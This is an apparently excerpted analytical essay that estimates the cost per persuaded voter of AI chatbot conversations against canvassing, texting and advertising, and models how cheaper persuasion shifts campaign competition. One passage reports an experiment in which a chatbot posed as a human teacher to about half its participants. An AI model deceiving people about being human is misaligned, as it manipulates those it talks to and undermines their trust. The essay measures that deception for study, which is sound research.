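The mainstream parties' prices, from €2 to €21 per vote, are below the central estimates from the American experiments on general elections, the lowest of which was $27 per net vote for Facebook advertisements. The canvassing estimates are higher still, partly because they count only persuasion, whereas this calculation also includes votes from people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Another likely reason for the low prices is that campaigns in both countries spend little by American standards. Both countries cap candidates' spending and ban political advertising on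 television and radio. A campaign's first leaflets probably win more votes than later advertisements, and Bekkouche and colleagues found that each additional euro bought less as spending rose.

Estimates based on election records can also overstate the effect of spending, a problem that randomisation avoids. Popular candidates attract both donations and votes, so money can appear to win votes that they would have won anyway. Candidates with more money may also have more volunteers, whose unpaid work makes the money look more effective.

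Bekkouche and colleagues addressed this with a natural experiment. France banned corporate donations to candidates in 1995, and President Chirac then called an early election in 1997, leaving candidates who had relied on companies little time to replace the money. Those candidates' share of spending fell, and so did their votes. This is good evidence that money wins some votes, but the prices in the table come from a different calculation, for which the natural experiment could not be used. In a simpler model, comparing candidates only with themselves in other elections cut the apparent effect of money by about half. A similar correction would roughly double the prices in the table.

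Other estimates for France differ. *The Price of a Vote* (Bekkouche and Cagé, 2018) put the price at about €6 per vote in legislative elections and €32 in municipal ones. François, Visser and Wilner (2022) also used France's campaign finance reforms, but they describe the effect of spending as "petit" (small) in their title.

Experiments measure the effect of a single tactic more reliably, but election records reflect the combined effect of everything a campaign buys, including effects that build up over many contacts. These cumulative effects could be important. Enos and Fowler (2015) estimate that whole presidential campaigns bring out millions of additional voters, even though experiments on single tactics usually find small effects on turnout.

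The price of a vote stayed fairly stable for most parties over more than two decades, even though the internet made communication cheaper. This may be because voters' attention remained scarce.

### The comparison in current dollars

The table below adjusts for inflation by adding about 30% to prices from 2020 and 45% to the television estimate, treating it as a 2012 price. These adjustments are crude because advertising prices do not necessarily follow consumer prices. Euros are converted at $1.15, without adjusting for inflation. "No maximum" means the confidence interval for the effect includes zero.

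| Method and contest | What the money buys | Cost per contact | Effect per contact | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing, general election | Persuaded voter | $4–25 | 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66) | $690–4,300; minimum $240, no maximum | Many experiments; contact cost is rough |
| Phone bank, general election | Persuaded voter | $2.80 | Same estimate, which pools calls and visits | $480; minimum $170, no maximum | Few experiments on calls alone; contact cost is assumed |
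| Canvassing, ballot measure | Persuaded voter | $4–25 | 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0) | $120–770; $80–1,700 across the interval | Many experiments, including mail and calls |
| Canvassing, high-profile election | Additional voter | $4–25 | 1.4–2.5 points | $160–1,800 | Reviews of many experiments |
| Canvassing, low-profile local election | Additional voter | $4–25 | About 8 points | $50–310 | One review |
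| Phone bank | Additional voter | $2.80 | 1–3 points | $90–280 | Vendor's summary of research |
| Facebook advertisements, presidential election | Net vote | 3.3 cents per view | 0.35–0.93 net votes per thousand views | $35–93; minimum $17, no maximum | One study |
| Online advertisements, presidential election | Additional voter among Biden leaners | $3.50 per targeted voter | 0.4 points | $870 | One study |
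| Television, presidential election | Net vote | – | – | $250 | One study |
| All spending, mainstream parties in France and the UK | Additional vote from any source | – | – | $2–24 | One study |
| All spending, UKIP, French Communists and National Front | Additional vote from any source | – | – | $6–107 | One study |

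## Calculating the estimate and testing its assumptions

In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a video advertisement. The version later published in the Journal of Experimental Political Science gives $75 as the top figure for chatbots, according to Hedrih. The chatbot's advantage depends on how much of each effect the researchers assumed would remain outside a survey.

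### The chatbot and the video tied

For the first experiment, in December 2024, the researchers recruited 5,150 people through Prolific. Some watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy, and others watched an unrelated video. The researchers picked the teacher's video because it had been very persuasive in earlier research. They based the chatbot's instructions on training materials for doorstep canvassers, telling it to listen, show compassion, use simple language and keep each reply under 60 words.

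On a five-point scale that averaged three questions about immigrants and college costs, the chatbot moved people by 0.363 points and the video by 0.349. Five weeks later, 3,412 people answered again, and the effects were 0.206 for the chatbot and 0.196 for the video. The difference between the chatbot and the video was not distinguishable from zero either time.

The chatbot told about half of its partners that it was an AI and told the rest that it was a human participant who worked as a teacher. The estimated immediate effect of posing as a human was 0.00 scale points, with a standard error of 0.033. The 95% confidence interval excludes a gain or loss of more than about a fifth of the chatbot's total effect. After five weeks, the estimated gain from posing as a human was 0.018 points, but this estimate is less precise, and the gain could be nearly half of the chatbot's remaining effect.

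The second experiment, in March 2025, had 5,267 participants, bringing the total to 10,417. It used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and replaced the long video with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the advertisement raised it by 19.1. The chatbot raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 12.5 points, compared with 9.7 for the advertisement. On letting transgender people use the restroom that matches their gender, the advertisement shifted opinion more than the chatbot did, by 9.8 points compared with 6.0.

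The advertisements and the chatbot both averaged 12.9 points. The pooled difference was 0.1 points in the advertisements' favour, with a standard error of 1.0, so either could be ahead by about two points. It is fair to call the average a tie, although the advertisement on transgender rights did better than the chatbot by more than chance would easily explain.

### From conversations to dollars

To calculate the cost per persuaded voter, Chen and colleagues assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, or one persuaded voter per 20 conversations. They then tried three ways of finding people to talk to.

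| | Meta advertisement | Meta advertisement offering $1 | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent on recruitment | $199.74 | $264.35 | – |
| Conversations | 55 | 102 | – |
| Cost per conversation, including about 5 cents of inference | $3.68 | $2.64 | $2.39 |
| Cost per persuaded voter at 5 points | $74 | $53 | $48 |

The first advertisement reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. Offering a $1 gift card brought in more people, but 59% of them typed nothing. Of the 102 who typed at least one message, 73 typed two or more. Counting only those 73 raises the cost to $3.67 per conversation and $73 per persuaded voter, so offering the gift card no longer saves money.

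For advertisements, the researchers used a price of $50 per thousand YouTube views, or 5 cents each, based on information from practitioners who had bought advertising during the 2024 election. They assumed that only 1% of the 5-point effect would survive in a real campaign, leaving 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 views. The cost per persuaded voter would then be $100. Google's figures of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views would lower it to between $5 and $16.

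The 5 points need a small correction. The paper reports the chatbot's effect on support for in-state tuition as 13 points immediately and 5 points five weeks later, but its appendix gives 15.5 and 6.9. The figures in the text are much closer to the averages across all three questions, which were 12.4 and 5.3. Using the appendix's tuition result lowers the $74 to $53.

Chance adds more uncertainty. The confidence interval for the 6.9-point effect runs from about 3.8 to 10 points, which implies a cost anywhere from $37 to $98. Another run of the first Meta advertisement could easily have produced anywhere from 41 to 72 conversations instead of 55. With the effect held at 5 points, that range alone would put the cost between $56 and $98.

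### Keeping 1% of one effect and 100% of the other

The 1% was the lowest answer in Chen and colleagues' survey of experts; the median was 14%. For conversations, the researchers assumed that all of the effect would survive, but acknowledged that this might be too generous.

Both assumptions favour the chatbot. They are reasonable for setting an upper limit on the danger, because even under them the chatbot is only 26% to 52% cheaper than the advertisement. But they are a poor basis for deciding which method is cheaper. Hedrih's article gives the two prices without mentioning either assumption, so a reader would think the prices are directly comparable.

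Applying the experts' median of 14% to both methods reverses the result. The advertisement then costs $7 per persuaded voter and the conversation $526.

This is because a conversation costs about 74 times as much as a view of the advertisement. If the two are equally persuasive in a survey and fade at the same rate, the conversation has to keep 74 times as large a share of its survey effect to persuade as cheaply. If advertisements keep 1%, the conversation has to keep at least 74%. If advertisements keep more than about 1.4%, persuading by conversation costs more even if the conversation keeps its full effect.

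However, $7 isn't a believable price for a presidential vote. It implies that an advertisement persuades seven people per thousand views, but the field experiment on Facebook and Instagram advertising described earlier found between 0.35 and 0.93 net votes per thousand. The 1% assumption implies 0.5 persuaded voters per thousand views, which fits much better.

The experts may have been right, because they were answering a different question. Chen and colleagues asked about attitudes to an immigration policy one day after someone saw the video. Those attitudes are easier to move than votes for president, and much of the effect can disappear after the first day. An analyst could reasonably use 14% for next-day opinion on a policy and about 1% for votes in a presidential race. Multiplying the 14% by a five-week effect also counts the first day's fading twice, which makes both the $7 and the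 $526 slightly too high.

### How much of its effect a conversation keeps

There is a good case for discounting conversations less than advertisements. Participants in the experiments had to watch the video, and the researchers told them to pay careful attention. At home, people can look away from an advertisement, which presumably explains much of the experts' discount. A voter who clicks on an invitation and types an answer is already paying attention. The campaign has also paid for the thousands of people who saw the invitation and ignored it, so a further discount for inattention would count the same loss twice.

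Velez and colleagues conclude from their stealth experiment that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. The difficulty of getting people into one belongs mainly in the formula's attention cost, A. The ratio of their 1-point stealth effect to the 21-point effect of an open conversation, about 5%, would be the wrong field discount, because their stealth chatbot seldom got to raise the subject and said little when it did. A campaign that has paid for a conversation can argue openly from the first message.

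The persuasive effect is still likely to be somewhat smaller outside experiments. Chen and colleagues counted anyone who typed even one message, but the effect they assumed comes from experiments in which the median participant typed four. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their 14-minute conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Voters who click may also already have firm opinions.

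Field experiments with human persuaders offer a rough check. In general elections, personal contact by phone or at the door changed about 0.58% of votes. In surveys, chatbots moved voting intentions in the US presidential race by about 1.5 points, or perhaps 3 with newer models. About 40% of such an effect lasts a month, which leaves 0.6 to 1.2 points. If chatbots did only as well in the field as human campaigners, they would achieve between about half and nearly all of that remaining effect.

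This evidence is weak because the interval around 0.58 includes zero and a conversation at the door differs from one on a phone screen. Still, it is about conversations, while the experts' 14% is about video. One half is a reasonable working value for F, with a range from 0.14 to 1.

The same field results give a cost per persuaded voter without using F. If a $3.68 chatbot conversation persuaded as well as personal contact does in a general election, that cost would be $634. If it matched the 3.2-point effect of campaign contact on ballot measures, the cost would be $115.

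### Free computing saves a dollar

Of the $3.68 that Chen and colleagues paid for each conversation, $3.63 went on advertising. Dividing $3.63 by the lasting effect of 5 points (0.05) gives $73, so free inference would save about $1 per persuaded voter. The saving is just as small for the other two recruitment methods, whose costs would fall to $52 and $47. Raising the lasting effect from 5 points to 5.07 would save a campaign as much.

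Cheap inference could matter more if it let campaigns persuade more people per conversation by using better models or writing longer replies. At $3.68 per conversation, each 1% increase in the effect is worth about 3.7 cents. The long exchange priced earlier costs 12.7 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, about 8 cents more than Chen and colleagues paid, so it would justify the extra cost if it raised the effect by just over 2%.

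The long, instant replies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were about 43% more persuasive than short, slow ones. Long replies don't seem to have made people quit sooner, since conversations averaged 6.5 exchanges with long replies and 6.4 with short ones. If Chen and colleagues' chatbot, which had a 60-word limit, gained as much from long, instant replies, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $74 to $53.

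Falling model prices account for little of that saving. On Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship in 2025, the long exchange would have cost about 36 cents without caching, bringing the total to $56 per persuaded voter. A campaign that had to buy attention could already afford long replies from an expensive model. The later fall in price saves it another $3 per persuaded voter.

A larger model would also be worth its extra cost. In the 2025 British experiments, ten times as much computing added 1.6 points, or about 17% of the average effect. That gain would be worth 63 cents per conversation, while the extra inference would cost only 45 cents even if the larger model cost ten times as much to run.

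These gains may no longer be available. In their 2026 benchmark, Chen and colleagues tested newer chatbots that wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with 281 in the 2025 experiment. The newer chatbots raised support for in-state tuition by 20.3 points, the same as the older chatbot. On the minimum wage, their effect was 13.6 points, and the older chatbot's was 12.5.

The chatbots' lead over advertisements in the benchmark therefore came mostly from lower figures for the advertisements. The tuition advertisement's effect fell from 19.1 points in the earlier study to 13.5 in the later one. The later participants may have been harder to persuade, which would have hidden a real improvement in the chatbots. The researchers' reweighting of the minimum-wage result suggests this. But the comparison is not direct evidence that more words or a newer model lowered the cost of persuasion.

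The table shows how the 2025 estimate responds to each assumption. It starts from the unpaid Meta advertisement and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Assumption | Conversation | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| As published in the preprint | $74 | $100 |
| Inference is free | $73 | $100 |
| Inference costs ten times as much | $83 | $100 |
| Long replies on Fable raise the effect by 43% | $53 | $100 |
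| Google's prices for advertisements | $74 | $5–16 |
| Conversations keep 50% of their effect, advertisements 1% | $147 | $100 |
| Both keep 1%, the experts' lowest answer | $7,400 | $100 |
| Both keep 14%, the median | $526 | $7 |
| Both keep 60%, the highest answer | $123 | $1.70 |
| The immediate effect (13 points) counts in full | $28 | $38 |
| Only 15% of the immediate effect remains, as after about ten months | $189 | $256 |
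| 2026 effects on immigration, with the same fading | $47 | $96 |

Varying only the experts' answers changes the estimated cost of a conversation by a factor of 60, while varying the price of inference from zero to ten times its 2025 level changes it by 14%.

### Recalculating with 2026 figures

Newer results reduce the share of its effect that a conversation must keep to compete with an advertisement. With the effects from the 2026 benchmark, that share must be about 49 times the advertisement's on immigration and 32 times on the minimum wage, instead of 74 times. The multiple may be lower still for presidential candidates. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* describes a chatbot's 3.9-point shift towards Kamala Harris as four times the effect of video advertisements from 2016 and 2020, which would reduce the multiple to 18.

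A conversation that keeps half its effect would be cheaper than advertisements if they keep only 1% of theirs, but more expensive if they keep 14%. The comparison for presidential candidates also uses a chatbot from one study and advertisements from others. According to the 2026 benchmark, differences in participants and settings make such comparisons unreliable.

A campaign today would probably invite voters by text. If about one text in a hundred leads to a conversation, each conversation costs roughly $3.60, including the invitations and six short answers. Inference on a cheap model accounts for a fraction of a cent of that. The next table shows $3.60 divided by the effects estimated earlier for different contests, assuming that the conversation takes place about a month before the vote and that 40% of the effect lasts.

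| Contest | Immediate effect | All of it survives in the field | Half survives | 14% survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential race, 2024 models | 1.5 points | $600 | $1,200 | $4,290 |
| US presidential race, allowing for better models | 3 points | $300 | $600 | $2,140 |
| National races like those in Canada and Poland | 5 points | $180 | $360 | $1,290 |
| A policy on which many people can change sides | 20 points | $45 | $90 | $320 |

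Talking to voters ten months before the election would multiply these costs by about 2.7, while waiting until the last two weeks might cut them by a third. Texting costs range from about $1.50 to $5 per conversation. Combining all the favourable assumptions gives $13 per persuaded voter, and all the unfavourable ones about $16,000. Neither is likely, since every assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction. The middle column is a better guide, and gives $600 to $1,200 in a presidential race and about $90 on an unfamiliar policy.

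Even these cost estimates may be somewhat low, because they combine the price of short texts with effects measured mostly on longer replies. Correcting for that would raise them by about a fifth if the campaign sent long replies and about two fifths if it sent short ones.

The side a campaign takes could matter more than the length of its replies. In November 2025, the four models in the benchmark moved opponents by 17 to 26 points when they argued for in-state tuition or a higher minimum wage, and by 8 to 12 points when they argued against. On those figures, the campaign against such a policy would pay about twice as much per persuaded voter. But the two groups of opponents were different people, and those who started out against the policies may have been easier to move, so the models may not be better at arguing for liberal positions.

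### Chatbots against the alternatives

The final table compares these results with the costs of human contact and advertising, all per persuaded voter. The advertising studies counted net votes, so their costs are doubled on the assumption that every vote gained came from someone who switched sides. The chatbot costs are based on the assumption that the effect in the field is half the effect in the survey.

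| Method | US general election | Ballot measure or unfamiliar policy |
|---|---|---|
| AI conversation by text | $600–1,200 | $90–360 |
| Canvassing | $690–4,300, no maximum | $120–770 |
| Phone bank | $480, no maximum | – |
| Facebook advertisements | $70–190, no maximum | – |
| Television | $500 | – |
| AI conversation that the voter starts, computing only | $0.30–42 | $0.04–13 |

AI conversations by text look competitive with canvassing, mainly because a text conversation costs $3.60 and a doorstep conversation costs $4 to $25, though an efficient canvassing operation could match them. AI conversations compare badly with Facebook advertisements in a presidential race, at least on the central estimates.

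The cost estimates for canvassing and advertising rest on field studies, most of them on real campaigns. Nobody has yet measured the effect of AI texting on votes in the same way, so its row depends on a field discount that is little better than an educated guess. A randomised experiment that texted some voters and not others, and surveyed both groups shortly before the election, would improve the estimate more than any further work on the price of computing.

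The last row applies only when voters raise the subject themselves on a chatbot whose owner wants to persuade them. The only cost is then computing, and the estimates range from the cost of using the cheapest current model to that of the most expensive.

### How many voters a chatbot can reach

Chen and colleagues were more worried about scale than about cost. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering $1, and 73 of them typed at least two messages. If the advertisement reached 130 million adults and drew responses at the same rate, it would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The researchers thought this estimate might be optimistic, because people may respond more readily to a university than to a campaign.

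They contrasted this with YouTube, which estimated that a month of advertising would reach 42 million people. If each person saw the ad once, that would yield 21,000 votes, and they concluded that advertising is much easier to scale. But the two methods yield almost the same number of votes per thousand people reached, about 0.44 for the Meta invitation and 0.5 for YouTube.

That similarity depends on the same uneven discounts as the costs. If both methods kept 14% of their survey effect, the Meta invitation would yield about 8,000 votes from 130 million people, and YouTube would yield 294,000 from 42 million. The conclusion that advertising scales better is therefore stronger than it appears from the researchers' numbers, unless conversations keep far more of their effect than advertisements do. Advertisers can also repeat an advertisement to the same person many times, whereas nobody has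 shown that a second conversation adds much to the first.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue more generally that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how much they persuade each viewer, so reach can matter more than persuasiveness.

Texting has the same limit. The group that texted 1.1 million people before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election received about 10,000 replies. Suppose every reply had led to a full conversation with an immediate effect of 5 points, half of that effect had held up in the field, and 60% of the remainder had lasted until the vote. The campaign would then have persuaded about 150 people, at roughly $240 each.

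In a presidential race, texting 100 million voters would produce about a million conversations and cost around $3.6 million. At the working values above, that would persuade 3,000 to 6,000 people nationwide. A presidential campaign can easily afford $3.6 million, but it can't buy many more conversations this way unless more voters reply.

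## Working out how cheaper persuasion changes what campaigns do

Cheaper persuasion can increase the amount of campaigning while leaving budgets unchanged. If the cost of persuading a voter halved, a campaign could persuade as many voters for half the money. But its opponent's costs would halve too, so a campaign that cut its spending while its opponent did not would fall behind.

### The same money buys twice as much

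Economists often analyse this kind of rivalry with a contest model that Gordon Tullock developed. Two sides compete for a prize worth V, here the value of winning the election to a campaign and its backers. Side 1 buys x1 units of persuasion and side 2 buys x2. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total, so side 1's chance is x1/(x1 + x2). If each unit costs c, side 1's expected gain is

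V × x1/(x1 + x2) − c × x1

Side 1 keeps buying until one more unit adds only as much to its expected winnings as it costs, which happens when

V × x2/(x1 + x2)² = c

Two sides that pay the same price buy the same amount, x, and the left-hand side of the equation becomes V/(4x). Each side therefore buys V/(4c) units and spends V/4. The price affects how much persuasion each side buys but not how much it spends.

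The price does matter when one side pays less than the other. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) shows that both sides still spend the same amount, so c1 × x1 = c2 × x2, where c is the price each side pays per unit of persuasion and x is the number of units it buys. Side 1's chance of winning is then c2/(c1 + c2).

The table applies these formulas to a prize worth $20 million. The $600 price is the low end of the earlier estimate for AI texting in a presidential race.

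| | Both pay $600 per persuaded voter | Both pay $300 | Side 1 pays $300, side 2 pays $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters side 1 persuades | 8,333 | 16,667 | 14,815 |
| Voters side 2 persuades | 8,333 | 16,667 | 7,407 |
| Spending by each side | $5 million | $5 million | $4.4 million |
| Side 1's chance of winning | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Side 1's expected gain after spending | $5 million | $5 million | $8.9 million |
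| Side 2's expected gain after spending | $5 million | $5 million | $2.2 million |

In the last column, one side persuades twice as many people as the other, but campaign finance reports would show the same budget for each, and a spending cap would apply equally to both.

The table also shows why both sides would adopt a cheaper method. The first side to adopt it gains $3.9 million, and the other loses $2.8 million until it adopts it too. Once both have it, neither is better off than before, and both have paid to set it up.

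Cheaper computing alone would give little advantage to campaigns that pay for attention, since free inference would have saved only about $1 of the $74 that Chen and colleagues estimated it cost to persuade one voter. Replacing paid staff could matter more. At the prices given earlier, paying people to answer voters' texts adds about $5 to the $3.60 cost of a conversation. If bots and staff were equally persuasive and the campaigns competed only by text, the side with bots would have a 70% chance of winning. A campaign without bots could avoid most of this disadvantage if it had enough volunteers.

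### What the contest leaves out

The direction of the changes in the table is more reliable than the amounts. Dickson et al. discuss the long-standing puzzle of why people in these contests spend less than the model predicts when the stakes are large and more when the stakes are small, as they are in laboratory experiments. They suggest that each additional dollar of winnings matters less to people competing for a lot of money.

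The model also assumes that the outcome is fairly sensitive to persuasion. Fan and colleagues use a more general version, in which each side's chance of winning depends on x raised to a power r. Each side spends r × V/4 when costs are equal. In a general election where most voters have already decided, r is probably well below 1. At r = 0.5, each side in the example would spend $2.5 million, and paying half as much per persuaded voter would give side 1 a 59% chance instead of 67%. If AI made votes easier to change, r would rise, and campaigns would spend more even as each conversation got cheaper.

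A limit on the number of voters a campaign can reach has the opposite effect. Suppose neither side in the example can persuade more than 10,000 people, because no one else will reply. When the price falls from $600 to $300, each side would like to persuade 16,667 people but has to stop at 10,000, so its spending falls from $5 million to $3 million. Texting campaigns may already be in this position, since only about one text in a hundred starts a conversation.

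Opposing messages raise a different problem because only the ratio of people each side persuades matters in the model, so persuading two people against one is as good as persuading 20,000 against 10,000. In an election, a lead of 10,000 is worth far more than a lead of one. If both prices in the last column of the table halved again, side 1's chance would stay at 67%, but its net gain would double from 7,407 voters to 14,815. Cheaper persuasion could therefore increase an existing advantage even when it cuts both sides' costs by the same proportion.

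A small cost advantage can also add up across a legislature. A side whose persuasion costs a third less than its opponent's has a 60% chance of winning a single seat. With the same chance in each of 101 independent seats, it would win a majority about 98% of the time. Fan and colleagues show that the weaker side may then do better to withdraw than to keep paying for a contest it will probably lose. The 98% figure is too high for real elections because constituencies tend to swing together. Even so, a party competing for a legislature has more reason to worry about a small cost disadvantage than a candidate for one seat does.

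### Cheap messages make attention expensive

Voters who get too many messages stop reading them, so the price of a conversation depends partly on how many messages everyone else sends. *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2003) treats attention as a shared resource, like a fishery, that each sender uses without considering how much is left for the others. Recipients cannot tell which messages are worthwhile before opening them, so they open some at random. A sender sends a message if the value of having it read, multiplied by the chance that it is read, exceeds the cost of sending it. When that cost falls, senders with less to gain join in, and each message is less likely to be read.

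The Wisconsin campaign described earlier sent about 110 texts for each reply, which would cost $1.65 at 1.5 cents a text. If the price halved and campaigns responded by sending twice as many texts, but voters sent the same number of replies, each reply would take 220 texts and still cost $1.65, so campaigns would save nothing.

The cost per reply could even rise. In Anderson and de Palma's model, people read less when the average message becomes less worthwhile. If the number of texts doubled and total replies fell by a fifth, a campaign would have to send 275 texts for each reply. Each reply would then cost $2.06, even though each text cost half as much as before.

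Email spam can cost other people far more than it brings in. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $1 for every $100 that others lost.

By a rough calculation, political texting is much less wasteful than that. If each of the 1.1 million people who received the Wisconsin texts spent five seconds on one, and their time was worth $20 an hour, they lost about $31,000 worth of time. At $3.60 per conversation, the campaign would have spent about $36,000. The comparison isn't exact, because Rao and Reiley compared losses with revenue rather than spending. It also leaves out annoyance and the useful messages people miss when they start ignoring texts.

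One reason for the difference is that texts cost money to send. Anderson and de Palma quote Bill Gates's suggestion that charging perhaps a penny or less per email would deter spammers. Campaigns already pay 1.5 to 3.5 cents per text, yet a voter in Ohio says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that she sometimes got five political texts a day. A few cents does little to deter a campaign that thinks a vote is worth hundreds of dollars.

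Crowding is probably worst in close races. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a campaign that divides a limited number of contacts among 543 constituencies. It assumes diminishing returns, so four times as many contacts move the vote only twice as far. The campaign still wins the most seats by concentrating on marginal ones. The model leaves out rival campaigns, which would want to contact the same voters. Reply rates from safe seats may therefore overestimate those in marginal seats.

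Campaigns that use bots to answer voters can invite more of them to talk without hiring more staff, so they will probably send more invitations. Voters might welcome political texts more if the bots answer well, but they have to open a text before they can find out whether the bot does.

### What happens if rulers can reshape opinion

The contest model covers a single election. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that can pay to change public opinion over many years. In each period, circumstances determine which of two policies the elite wants, and it doesn't know which one it will want next. It can enact a policy only if at least half the public supports it. Enacting the policy it wants is worth a fixed amount, H, and each additional shift in opinion costs more than the last.

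In the final period, an elite that already has a majority does nothing. Otherwise, it spends enough to raise support to exactly 50%, as long as that costs less than H. In earlier periods, it also has to plan for a change in what it wants.

Suppose H is $100 million and the cost rises with the square of the change, so moving opinion 10 points costs $25 million and 20 points costs $100 million. The elite's preferred policy currently has 60% support, but the elite is equally likely to want the other policy next time. If it does nothing now, it has a 50% chance of paying $25 million later, an expected cost of $12.5 million. If it spends $2.8 million now to lower support for its own policy to about 57%, its total expected cost falls to $8.3 million.

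The elite pays to weaken its own majority because a closely divided public is cheaper to move in either direction. Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model never moves opinion away from an even split, and he calls this the "polarization pull". Polarization here means only that the public is evenly divided, not that the two halves dislike each other.

Cheaper persuasion makes it worthwhile to intervene in more situations. At 75% support, the elite in the example would leave opinion alone, but it would lower support to 67% if persuasion cost half as much. At 60%, halving the cost would not change its decision, because persuasion would be cheaper later as well as now. Kunievsky's proof that lower costs speed up the drift assumes that the value of future periods is fixed. His numerical solutions drop that assumption and also show elites intervening across a wider range of starting points.

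In the second version of the model, two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, which can reverse the drift. An evenly divided public is a risk to the current ruler, because the next one can win a majority at almost no cost. The current ruler may therefore prefer to build a majority so large that undoing it would cost the rival more than H. In the example, that takes 70% support. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock", because the rival still gets its way whenever circumstances lead it to want the policy that most people already support.

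This protection depends on persuasion staying fairly expensive. If the cost halved, a majority would have to reach 78% to be safe. If it fell below about a sixth of its original level, no majority would be safe, because the rival could afford to win back even a unanimous public. Similarly, in Kunievsky's long-run simulations, competition between rivals often keeps the public united when persuasion is expensive, but does not stop opinion from moving towards an even split when it is cheap.

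Kunievsky's result depends on opinion in a divided public being easy to shift. *Empirical validation of the polarization transition in a double-random field model* (2025) uses a different election model, in which opponents find polarization hard to undo. Candidates may then spend more to polarize voters and lock in an advantage, especially in partisan districts. The two models lead to opposite conclusions about whether dividing the public makes a majority more or less secure, and neither conclusion should be taken as a forecast.

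Current technology also falls far short of what Kunievsky's elites would need. Moving opinion by one point in an electorate of 150 million means persuading 1.5 million people. On the earlier estimates for an unfamiliar policy, texting 100 million voters would leave only about 40,000 people persuaded a month later. The owner of a very popular chatbot could reach more people, but the estimate for a chatbot that answers political questions is still only 525,000 people persuaded. Kunievsky also assumes that only the party in power tries to persuade voters, but in a democracy its opponents would try too.

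### Small campaigns and rich ones

Bailey and Torres (2025) argue in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that cheap chatbots could help campaigns with little money by letting them have personal contact with voters that used to require a large budget and staff. Ace Parsi's campaign in West Virginia fits that description. According to CBS News, he was running a difficult race in a heavily Republican state and used chatbots so that more voters would feel heard.

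A lower price doesn't by itself close the gap between rich and poor campaigns. If one candidate has $1 million and the other has $100,000, the first can buy ten times as much persuasion at any price they both pay. Poorer campaigns catch up only if their costs fall by more than their opponents' costs do. That could happen if only the richer campaigns could previously afford staff to answer voters.

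Voters' limited attention may help them more. In a district with 40,000 voters, texting everyone once would start about 400 conversations and cost about $1,440. Almost any candidate can afford that, and a rich opponent can't get many more conversations by spending more on texts. But by the earlier middle estimates, those conversations would persuade only about four people, and the rich candidate can still spend the rest of the budget on advertisements and canvassers.

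For an unknown candidate, campaign texts may be worth more than AI conversations. In UC Merced's *Receive a lot of campaign texts?*, political scientist Monroe compares the texts to road signs because they make a name familiar, and says they could be very cost-effective in local elections. Sending 40,000 short texts at 1.5 cents each costs $600 and doesn't require AI.

Larger organisations have an advantage in learning what works. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reports that the data that AI companies collected during the 2026 campaign will help target future advertisements at very specific audiences. NPR reports that texting bots record what each voter wants and that campaigns use this to shape later messages. As noted earlier, such data is probably more useful for choosing whom to contact than for improving the argument.

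Finding out which messages persuade takes a lot of conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two sets of instructions, a campaign would need to survey about 9,800 people for each, or nearly 20,000 in total. A local candidate with 400 conversations could not run that test. Vector Political, which had held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations by July 2026, could barely do so, and only if it pooled its clients' results and voters answered its surveys. The advantage may therefore go to vendors and national parties, and small campaigns would have to buy access to what they learn.

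Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting the technology faster than Democrats. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, thinks this is partly because Democrats worry more about AI's environmental footprint and its effect on unions. In the contest model, an early adopter has an advantage until its opponent catches up.

The 2026 midterms offer little evidence of a large Republican advantage. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republicans suffered heavy losses, and that James Talarico, one of the candidates most often targeted by deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas. But the midterms are a poor test, because this evidence concerns ads rather than conversations, and Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still lists the technology's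 effectiveness as an unanswered question.

### The power of suppliers

AI companies can refuse to serve some or all campaigns, but this seems to have had a limited effect so far. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that 39 congressional candidates disclosed paying for OpenAI subscriptions, despite the limits leading AI companies place on political use. However, the candidates could have used the subscriptions for routine office work rather than to persuade voters.

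A campaign that loses access to one model can switch to another, including an open-weight model it runs itself. If the replacement were 10% less persuasive, each persuaded voter would cost about 11% more, and the campaign's chance of winning an otherwise even contest would fall from 50% to about 47%. That could matter in a close race, but it is a much smaller disadvantage than paying staff to do the bot's work.

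Suppliers have more power over what their own chatbots tell voters, because they already have the attention that campaigns are trying to buy. Campaigns already write for those chatbots. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that campaigns are making the policy statements on their websites much more detailed. A small campaign can do this almost as cheaply as a large one. But neither candidate gains much once both have detailed websites, and the supplier still decides how its chatbot weighs them.

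## Testing whether a spending cap still binds

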